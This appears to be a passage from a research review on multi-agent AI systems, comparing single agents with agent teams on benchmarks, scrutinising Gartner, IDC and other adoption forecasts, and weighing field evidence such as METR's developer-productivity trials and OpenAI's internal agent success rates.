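Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and kept the prompts and tools the same. Their independent agents didn't vote. The system simply joined their answers together. These are the average success rates, some of them calculated from the published percentage changes:

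| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator and workers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The fourth kind of team, a hybrid, had a coordinator and also let workers message one another. It did better than the other teams on planning and software faults but worse than a single agent on both.

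A financial question can easily be divided among several agents, with one reading regulatory news, another studying company filings and a third looking at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, so the work can't be divided this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

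Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for a team with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the records of each run. The average failure rate rose much less, from 53% for one agent to 63% for independent agents, a factor of 1.2.

### Whether the budgets were equal

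Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent and a team with a coordinator had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. The step limits also differed. A single agent could take 10 steps, while three workers could take 45 in total (up to three each in each of five rounds). Perhaps the researchers equalized the tokens for reasoning but not those for messages.

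The gain on financial analysis may therefore come partly from extra computation. The losses on planning are more convincing because the teams did worse even though they apparently had more computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set the same limit on thinking tokens for one agent and for five kinds of team. They used questions that require several linked facts, and models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. They expected the single agent to win because of a theorem from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is a message written from C, then

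information about Y in C ≥ information about Y in M

A summary can leave out something useful but can't add anything that wasn't in the original. The theorem describes an ideal agent that makes perfect use of everything it sees. Real models miss details in long or confusing material, so a team might do better in those cases.

With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. The single agent had lost nearly all of its lead, although it usually used fewer of its allotted tokens. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, where debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. These leads were mostly within the margin of error, and Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's token counts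 are approximate.

The researchers also replaced some of the words or word fragments in the material with random ones. The single agent still did better when 30% were replaced, but at 70% a team working in sequence did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the team ahead. Long documents alone may therefore give firms little reason to use a team.

The single agent and the sequential team failed on partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, out of 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. The single agent scored 33% overall and the team 29%, but a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39%. That would require running both, and a judge that good may not exist.

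Tran and Kiela's questions involved no tools, which limits how far their result extends. The theorem assumes that the team's messages come from material the single agent already has. As in the financial tasks, workers that search different sources can collect information that a single agent with a limited number of steps would never see.

### How many agents

Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when agents built applications together, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as agents were added. The team with the lowest use per agent therefore isn't necessarily the one that uses the fewest tokens. For example, eight agents using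 10,000 tokens each would use 80,000 in total, while four using 15,000 each would use 60,000.

### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues used their 260 results to build a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement of agents will do on a given task. Its inputs are the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of how the team communicates. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice.

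In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) describe this as success on "87% of unseen tasks". That overstates the result, because the held-back cases were new combinations on benchmarks already used to fit the statistical model. Predicting scores on an entirely new benchmark was much harder.

The statistical model also predicted actual scores poorly, explaining 37% of the variation in held-back data. A simpler version with only general ability, tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the measurements of communication added very little. The earlier edition of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which used four benchmarks, had reported 51%. The drop after two more benchmarks were added suggests that the pattern depended heavily on the original tasks.

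A better test came from three newer models that had played no part in the fit. Kim and colleagues ran them on the web research benchmark:

| Model | One agent | Coordinator and workers | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The statistical model predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a score of 56%, and was wrong each time. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid did worse than a single agent. The simple rule of using peers because they had done best on this benchmark before would have picked the best or joint best arrangement twice. Three cases on one benchmark can't settle much, but they are the closest thing here to a real forecast.

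### What failure classifications can predict

Studying how teams of agents fail can also help anticipate how they will perform. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of more than 200 runs by seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. In the April 2025 version of the paper, 42% of failures were specification problems, such as an agent ignoring its instructions or failing to recognize when to stop. Another 37% were breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input, and 21% were failures to check the work properly.

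In the first round, the people labelling the runs barely agreed on the categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). After they revised the definitions together, kappa rose to 0.88, though this check covered only 15 runs. The later conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has more than 1,600 labelled runs.

A list of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better, since a single agent can also ignore instructions or stop too early. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also leaves this question open when it reports that three multi-agent systems failed in at least 536 of 600 runs on web tasks, most of which came from a set chosen for its difficulty. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication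 problems occur in successful runs.

Cemri and colleagues forecast that better models won't be enough to remove these failures, because many come from how people organize the agents. The evidence so far is mixed. *MASLab* (2025) reports that a small model's failure to follow a required output format caused more than half of one system's errors on two of three benchmarks. Better models should make fewer such errors. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied a new kind of team, in which agents serve different people and hold private information, and found failures missing from Cemri and colleagues' 2025 list, including never discovering what another agent could do. Three types of failure on that list didn't arise.

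*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* suggests that designers may be able to predict the type of failure from a team's design alone. However, the match with the 2025 list is based on three case studies, one of which fits only loosely.

### Better single agents or better delegation

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, the gain from adding agents should disappear on any fixed set of tasks as models improve. On tasks involving software faults, GPT-5 nano scored 5% alone and 35% with a coordinator, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% alone and at most 70% in a team.

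The 45% threshold is less certain than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. Their strictest check still shows that teams do well on tasks where one agent does well, but the term for shrinking gains is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). They report that the threshold correctly separated gains from losses in 94% of cases (15 of 16) on the software and command-line benchmarks. That count appears to use each model's best team. With the average of its four teams, the figure is 13 of 16. Each score came from only 20 tasks, so a model that scored low by chance when working alone would seem to benefit from a team even if teams made no difference.

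Even if the threshold is right, better models won't necessarily make teams obsolete, because people give better models harder work. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than any model in the original experiments, yet it scored only 36% alone on web research and gained 14 points from working with other agents. In Tran and Kiela's comparison of successive Gemini versions, however, the sequential team never gained a consistent lead over the single agent, although newer versions improved both.

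The researchers in both experiments also fixed the division of work in advance, and the models had to follow that plan even when it made no sense, as in Minecraft. An agent that had learned when to delegate could work alone on such tasks and get help with financial analysis. Choosing the best arrangement for each of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks with hindsight would raise the average success rate from about 45.5% to 51.4%. Financial analysis accounts for 4.7 of those 5.9 points. A forecast of how many firms will use multi-agent systems therefore depends heavily on how much of their work divides as neatly as those financial questions.

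## Industry forecasts of AI agents, and counts of agents in use

Most of the widely quoted forecasts of agent use come from Gartner and IDC, two companies that sell research and advice on technology markets. Gartner published forecasts about shares of applications and projects in June 2025 (Gartner, 2025) and August 2025 (Gartner, 2025). IDC also forecasts the number of agents. Its *Agent Adoption* (2025) forecasts more than a billion by 2029, and Microsoft's *Agent Readiness Framework* quotes an earlier IDC forecast of 1.3 billion by 2028. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) projects trillions of agents by 2036, by far the largest of these numbers.

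### Wording, baselines and due dates

| Source | Wording | Starting value | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, August 2025 | "Forty percent of enterprise applications will be integrated with task-specific AI agents" | under 5% in 2025 | end of 2026 |
| IDC, Asia/Pacific | "37% of A1000 firms will use agentic AI beyond pilots" | not given | 2026 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | not given | end of 2027 |
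| Gartner, August 2025 | "one-third of agentic AI implementations will combine agents with different skills" | not given | 2027 |
| IDC, December 2025 | "G2000 agent use will increase tenfold" | not given | 2027 |
| IDC, December 2025 | "agentic automation will enhance capabilities in over 40% of enterprise applications" | not given | 2027 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI" | under 1% in 2024 | 2028 |
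| Gartner, June 2025 | "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions will be made autonomously" | 0% in 2024 | 2028 |
| IDC, May 2025 | "1.3 billion AI agents" | not given | 2028 |
| IDC, December 2025 | "actively deployed AI agents will exceed 1 billion worldwide" | about 25 million in 2025 | 2029 |
| Refai-Ahmed and colleagues | "potentially 2-5 trillion" agents | 50 to 100 billion in 2026 | 2036 |

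The G2000 is a group of large companies worldwide, and the A1000 is a similar group in Asia and the Pacific. IDC published the A1000 forecast in a regional edition of its yearly predictions.

Gartner's two forecasts for applications are hard to reconcile. In June it expected 33% of enterprise software to include agentic AI by 2028. In August it expected 40% to include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Gartner may have meant something more demanding by "agentic AI", but in its August release it treats task-specific agents as a stage of agentic AI. If the August forecast comes true, the June one will presumably have come true well before 2028.

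The August release is also inconsistent. Gartner opens with 40% but later predicts "up to 40%", which 6% would satisfy. Gartner revised the text ten days after publication. The original version (Gartner, 2025) gave the deadline as "by 2026", which could mean the start of that year, and presented a 30% share of application revenue by 2035 as a forecast. In the revision, Gartner wrote "by the end of 2026" and called the revenue figure a best case. A quotation from Gartner analyst Anushree Verma also changed. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Set to Reshape 40% of Enterprise Applications by 2026*, she expects "multiagent ecosystems by 2029", but the revised quotation has no year.

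IDC's forecasts also differ from one another. Its forecast of a rise from 25 million agents in 2025 to a billion in 2029 means the number would multiply by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, there would be about 400 million agents in 2028, less than a third of the 1.3 billion IDC had forecast for that year seven months earlier. Between those two forecasts, IDC (2025) predicted that the number of third-party and custom-built agents used by enterprises would increase tenfold over five years. Either IDC revised its forecast twice or it counted different things in the three forecasts.

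### What the forecasters disclose

In its releases, Gartner doesn't explain how it made the application forecasts or which applications it examined to get a baseline of under 5%, and it refers readers to reports for paying clients. For the forecast of cancellations, Gartner cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% conservatively. People who attend a webinar on the subject are not a random sample of companies, and a poll about investment can't show how many projects companies will cancel.

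IDC says its model, the Agent Economics Adoption and Delivery Model, tracks agents by type, region and sector, but its article gives no equations or error ranges. IDC expects the agents of 2029 to carry out 217 billion actions a day and consume 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls", or about 17 per action. If those are tokens, each action would use about one short sentence of text, which is far too little for an agent that has to read anything. If many of them are calls to other software, the total mixes two different units.

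The forecasters also have commercial interests. In its August release, Gartner warns software executives that they have three to six months to set a strategy, and it sells that kind of advice. IDC wrote its December article for technology vendors. Microsoft sponsored the forecast of 1.3 billion agents, and Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* reports that Microsoft cited it at the launch of Agent 365, a product for managing agents. The team behind the forecast of trillions includes staff of AMD, which sells chips, and Ericsson, which sells network equipment. These interests don't make the numbers wrong. Gartner's forecast of cancellations does little to promote agents, though the release does promote a report on how to avoid failure.

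### Diffusion curves and their ceilings

Forecasters often assume that a new technology spreads along an S-curve. At first each user helps to persuade others, so the number of users grows by a roughly constant percentage. Later, fewer people are left to persuade and growth slows. If N is the number of users, r the early growth rate and K the ceiling, then

growth per year = r × N × (1 − N/K)

The solution is the logistic curve that forecasters also fit to benchmark scores, with a ceiling of K instead of 100%:

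N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half of K. Nobody knows the ceiling for agents, and early data are a poor guide to it. While N is far below K, the term N/K is close to zero, so growth is about r × N whatever the ceiling is.

In an invented example, yearly surveys find that 1%, then 2%, then 4% of firms use multi-agent systems. These two logistic curves both fit:

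| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 17.0% | 41.5% |
| 8 | 19.3% | 74.5% |

Before rounding, the two curves differ by 0.05 percentage points in year 1. A survey of 1,000 firms would have a standard error of about 0.44 points at that level, which is too large to distinguish them. By year 8, one forecast is nearly four times the other.

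Refai-Ahmed and colleagues choose their ceiling rather than estimate it. They begin with an exponential curve that has no ceiling, where t is years after 2026:

agents in billions = 25 × 1.05^t × 2 × 50^(t/10)

The forecast multiplies the number of internet-connected devices, which starts at 25 billion and grows 5% a year, by the number of agents per device, which rises from 2 to 100. The result for 2036 is 4.1 trillion agents. It depends almost entirely on the assumption of 100 agents per device, which is based on industry trends and other forecasts rather than on a count.

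The logistic curve has a ceiling of 5 trillion agents and a growth rate (r) of 0.4. It starts at 50 billion agents and reaches 1.8 trillion in 2036. With a ceiling of 500 billion and the same starting value and growth rate, it would reach about 430 billion that year.

Their third curve, the Gompertz, begins to slow at 37% of its ceiling instead of 50%. They print it as

N(t) = K × exp(−exp(B − rt)), with B = ln(K/N₀)

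where N₀ is the initial number of agents. This seems to contain a mistake, because at t = 0 it gives practically no agents instead of 50 billion. It then reaches 0.8 trillion in 2036. Setting B to ln(ln(K/N₀)) makes the curve start in the right place and reach 4.6 trillion. The error may be only in the printed formula, but it changes the answer almost sixfold.

Refai-Ahmed and colleagues also report that changing the growth rates by 1% changes the results by up to 30%. They take this to confirm that the model is robust, but it looks more like a reason to be cautious about the results.

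The starting value is a bigger problem than the curve. IDC's figures imply about 60 million agents in 2026, while Refai-Ahmed and colleagues start with 50 to 100 billion, roughly a thousand times as many. Their count includes chatbots, AI built into devices, and microservices (small programs that each do one job within a larger system), so the two forecasts cover different things.

### Agents on offer, agents in use and agents that work together

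Suppose a company has 100 applications. Suppliers have added an agent to 40 of them, staff regularly use 12 of those agents, and 2 of the 12 pass work to another agent. An analyst could report agent adoption of 40%, 12% or 2%. Gartner's forecast for the end of 2026 uses the first measure, the share of applications that include an agent. Suppliers can raise that share with a software update, even if nobody uses the new feature.

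Counts of agent vendors and surveys of agent use both depend on how "agent" is defined. Gartner complains that vendors relabel chatbots and older automation software as agents, which it calls "agent washing". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were genuine. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025. Three-quarters said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent or had already deployed one, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight.

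Organizations that try or use agents are not always satisfied with them. Gartner (2025) found that 81% of marketing-technology leaders were piloting agents or had already introduced them. Of that group, 45% said their vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

### Surveys of firms

The consulting firm McKinsey provides the best year-to-year comparison. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) define agents as systems that can plan and carry out several workflow steps on their own. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

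The survey ran online in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* reports 1,993 participants in the 2025 round. With 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026, the margin of error is about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise. But respondents chose to answer a consultancy's questions about AI, and their firms may well be keener on AI than average.

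An organisation needs only one function to count towards the 40%. Of all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, the most common function, and 3% in manufacturing. In *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of IDC slides (Perilli, 2026), 60% of 992 respondents said their enterprises were investing in agents for IT. The samples differ, but the IDC figure is probably higher mainly because it measures investment in agents rather than wide use.

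Two rounds of a survey can't show where adoption will level off. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve through McKinsey's 27% and 40% gives 55% of large organisations in 2027 and 88% in 2030. If the ceiling is 50%, the curve gives 47% in 2027 and 50% in 2030. Both curves fit the data exactly because each has two adjustable parameters and there are only two data points.

The US Census Bureau also asks firms whether they use any kind of AI. A firm whose staff use only a chatbot can answer yes, so the results can't show whether a forecast about agents was right.

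Company surveys can also miss agents that managers don't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developers' computing environments, 43% of which ran two or more AI coding tools. These tools are separate agents unless one passes work to another. The vendor says companies' security programmes detect about a third of the AI their organisations use, though it benefits from that claim because it sells security software. The paper also cites a study of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which estimated that 22% to 29% used coding agents.

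In their own experiment, a single scan with the detector they built for Windows computers had about a one-in-three chance of finding an agent that ran only now and then. If 300 such agents exist, one scan would find about 100. A day of hourly scans would find nearly all of them, provided the scans are independent. A count of agents "in use" therefore needs a period as well as a definition. It also needs a rule for temporary copies. A coding agent that starts five helpers for ten minutes could count as one agent or six. Counting the helpers separately would also mean counting all 200,000 parallel copies in the AI 2027 scenario, although one company runs them.

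### Developers, tools and conference talks

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. They received 306 survey responses in 2025 and kept the 86 that described systems in production or in pilots. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 67 systems whose main users the respondents identified, 62 served people directly and five served other software, a category that includes other agents.

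That finding suggests few of these agents work for other agents outside their own system, though some systems may contain several agents. The paper also found that 59% of the systems use more than one AI model, but these systems don't necessarily contain more than one agent. A single agent can send easy steps to a cheaper model, and some teams keep an old model running because the new one breaks their system.

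Pan and colleagues found respondents through events on AI agents, an online course and their own professional networks. They warn against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is. It would also be wrong to conclude from 86 out of 306 that 28% of agent projects reach deployment.

Counts from software repositories don't depend on who answers a survey. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools that developers had created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads.

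This is good evidence that agents are doing more than reading, and that programmers use them most. It doesn't show how many agents exist, because one agent may use 20 tools and a thousand agents may share one. Stein had download figures for 42,498 of the tools but could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. The data also omit tools that companies build for internal use, which probably makes software development look more dominant than it is.

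In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) used practitioners' conference talks to study how companies design their systems. They gathered 234 talks and analysed 138 of them with a language model, whose output was checked by other models and two of the researchers. Many of the designs they list involve several agents, such as a supervisor that assigns tasks or a group that votes. Some speakers advised starting with as few agents as possible and adding more only when this measurably improves results. The review doesn't report what share of companies use each design, and companies with something unusual to show are more likely to give a talk. Its introduction cites Gartner's 40% forecast as background, an example of an undocumented number entering the research literature.

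### Deliberately connected agents are rare

The most direct evidence on multi-agent systems in organisations comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Organisations have several agents but mostly don't connect them, and Reid and colleagues had yet to see one deliberately link agents across several business functions.

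Customer-facing systems sometimes use several agents that interact very little. One agent may read a customer's question and pass it to a specialist agent, along with everything the customer wrote. Often only one agent is active at a time, and the two never discuss anything. Strictly speaking, this is still a multi-agent system because one agent passes work to another, but the agents have little opportunity to correct or mislead each other.

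Reid and colleagues name two exceptions. Agents that work for different employees can affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase, although nobody planned for them to interact. Commercial coding agents already start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

Coding is a large exception. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents report scaling coding agents, rising to 31% in large organisations. Many firms may therefore run multi-agent systems inside products they bought, without even knowing it. Companies seem to rarely connect their own agents, for example by having a sales agent negotiate delivery dates with a logistics agent.

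The evidence is thin. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, give no percentages, and describe their findings as a snapshot of mid-2026. But their sources include likely early adopters, such as agent start-ups, and these mostly supplied agents with narrow tasks. The finding also fits what developers told Pan and colleagues, that they deliberately gave up some capability to keep agents under control. The finding deserves more weight than forecasts that disclose no data.

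### Which forecasts have come true

None of the forecasts in the table below has clearly come true. The list adds two forecasts whose dates have passed, one about AI assistants from Gartner's August 2025 release and one that McKinsey's respondents made in 2025 about their own workforces.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: most enterprise applications have AI assistants | end of 2025 | Impossible to settle without a count of applications |
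| McKinsey's respondents: 32% expect AI to reduce their workforce | mid-2026 | Missed: 14% reported a reduction |
| Gartner: 40% of applications have task-specific agents | end of 2026 | Impossible to settle as worded |
| IDC: 37% of A1000 firms use agentic AI beyond pilots | 2026 | Impossible to settle unless IDC publishes a matching survey |
| Gartner: over 40% of agentic projects cancelled | end of 2027 | Not yet due |
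| Gartner: a third of implementations combine agents | 2027 | Not yet due; unlikely if coding tools don't count |
| IDC: tenfold agent use, and 40% of applications enhanced | 2027 | Not yet due; no published baseline |
| Gartner: 33% of applications include agentic AI | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Gartner: 15% of work decisions made autonomously | 2028 | Not yet due; nobody counts work decisions |
| IDC: a billion agents or more | 2028 and 2029 | Not yet due; depends on IDC's definition |
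| Refai-Ahmed and colleagues: 2 to 5 trillion agents | 2036 | Not yet due; starting value in doubt |

Gartner's 40% forecast could easily come true on the loosest reading, where any product whose supplier advertises an agent counts. Reid and colleagues confirm that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software. On a strict reading, someone would have to test whether each product can complete a whole task, as Gartner's own description of an agent requires. Both readings need a list of enterprise applications, and the result depends on whether a suite that thousands of companies use counts once or thousands of times. McKinsey's 40% for large organisations cannot be used to check the forecast, because it is the share of organisations that use agents rather than of applications that contain them.

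Gartner's forecast of cancellations has a similar gap because it doesn't specify which projects the rate covers. Suppose companies start 100 projects in 2025 and another 200 in 2027, and by the end of 2027 they have canceled 45 of the first group and 10 of the second. The cancellation rate is 45% for the first group and 18% for all 300 projects. A fair test would follow a fixed group of projects from the date of the forecast, and would need a rule for projects that continue under another name.

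The missed workforce forecast is different because Tinkoff and colleagues asked about the same thing before and after. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern. Part of the miss may come from the form of the question. If everyone who predicted a reduction had thought it 60% likely, only about 19% of the whole sample should have later reported one, plus some from firms that expected no change. The share of respondents expecting a reduction in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

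The forecast to watch for multi-agent systems is Gartner's, that a third of agent implementations will combine agents with "different skills" by 2027. Reid and colleagues' findings suggest that most business functions are far from that share. But the share could already be substantial if every coding tool that starts helper agents counts. The "different skills" condition might exclude helpers that are copies of one model with different instructions, so anyone scoring the forecast first needs to decide whether they count.

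## Evidence from real work: company records and field trials

Researchers have tried to measure more directly how much useful work AI agents do, by timing people working with and without AI and by studying the records of companies that use it heavily. The number of companies that use agents doesn't show this, and neither do scores on tidy benchmark tasks.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

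*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known field experiment, which METR ran with 16 developers on mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

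Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Everyone had expected the opposite:

| Forecast | Expected change in working time | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in economics | −39% | 1.95 |
| Experts in machine learning | −38% | 1.92 |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% | 1.57 |
| Baseline: AI makes no difference | 0% | 1.19 |

The baseline was more accurate than the forecasts of all three groups. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' forecast of their working time was too low by a factor of 1.34. This is a single outcome, so it can't show that these groups forecast badly in general. But even after finishing, the developers wrongly estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

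The trial covered work where AI could help relatively little. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who has known such a project for years needs less help than a newcomer.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

The trial used tools from February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

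If the errors in the two experiments were independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably not just chance. But METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because developers who were keen on AI chose not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

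Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length, for an average saving of 18.5%. If developers keep those 30 tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will measure 5%. The real bias was probably smaller, since METR thinks these choices affected a minority of developers and tasks. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

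METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but can't say by how much, so the 2025 slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. The gap between what people believed and what the researchers measured may have lasted longer. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) reports a median claim that AI tools made people three times as fast, with a smaller gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Respondents estimated in hindsight that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, the same spring that AI was slowing down the 16 developers in METR's trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both could be right, but only the trial had a comparison group.

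### What OpenAI's records show

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents. In the first, from 6 September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both can be true because a system can do some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take hours.

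The November report has a longer series and a revised method. OpenAI gives the success rates in the first two rows of this table. The last two rows are rough estimates made by fitting METR's time-horizon curve to those rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
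| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. If October's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested.

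These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and model-serving code, the success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the work were monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the gain. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement, since people tend to give better agents harder work.

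### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used the two companies' charts to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

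Naam derives the benchmark figures in this comparison from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using the five-point rule of thumb, rather than from METR measurements. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for early Mythos, which is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. These ratios don't depend on the conversion from index scores, but they likely understate the gap, since newer models probably do better than early Mythos.

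Part of the remaining gap comes from how people are timed. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field well might be as much as ten times faster. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, or a lag of seven or eight months if horizons double every four months. The lag is probably longer, because ten is the top of the range. OpenAI also had to estimate how long its tasks would take a person, and those estimates could be too high or too low.

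Ambiguous or impossible tasks lower an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on tasks that can be done, but 15% of the requests in a company's records are impossible because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the same METR curve, it can do that only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by three-quarters, while its 50% horizon falls by 30%, to 2 hours and 48 minutes.

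Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. He doesn't mention a similar correction for Google. A steady share of requests that nobody could fulfil could also explain why the 80% horizon barely grew in OpenAI's data while the 50% horizon more than doubled, since better models would still fail at those requests.

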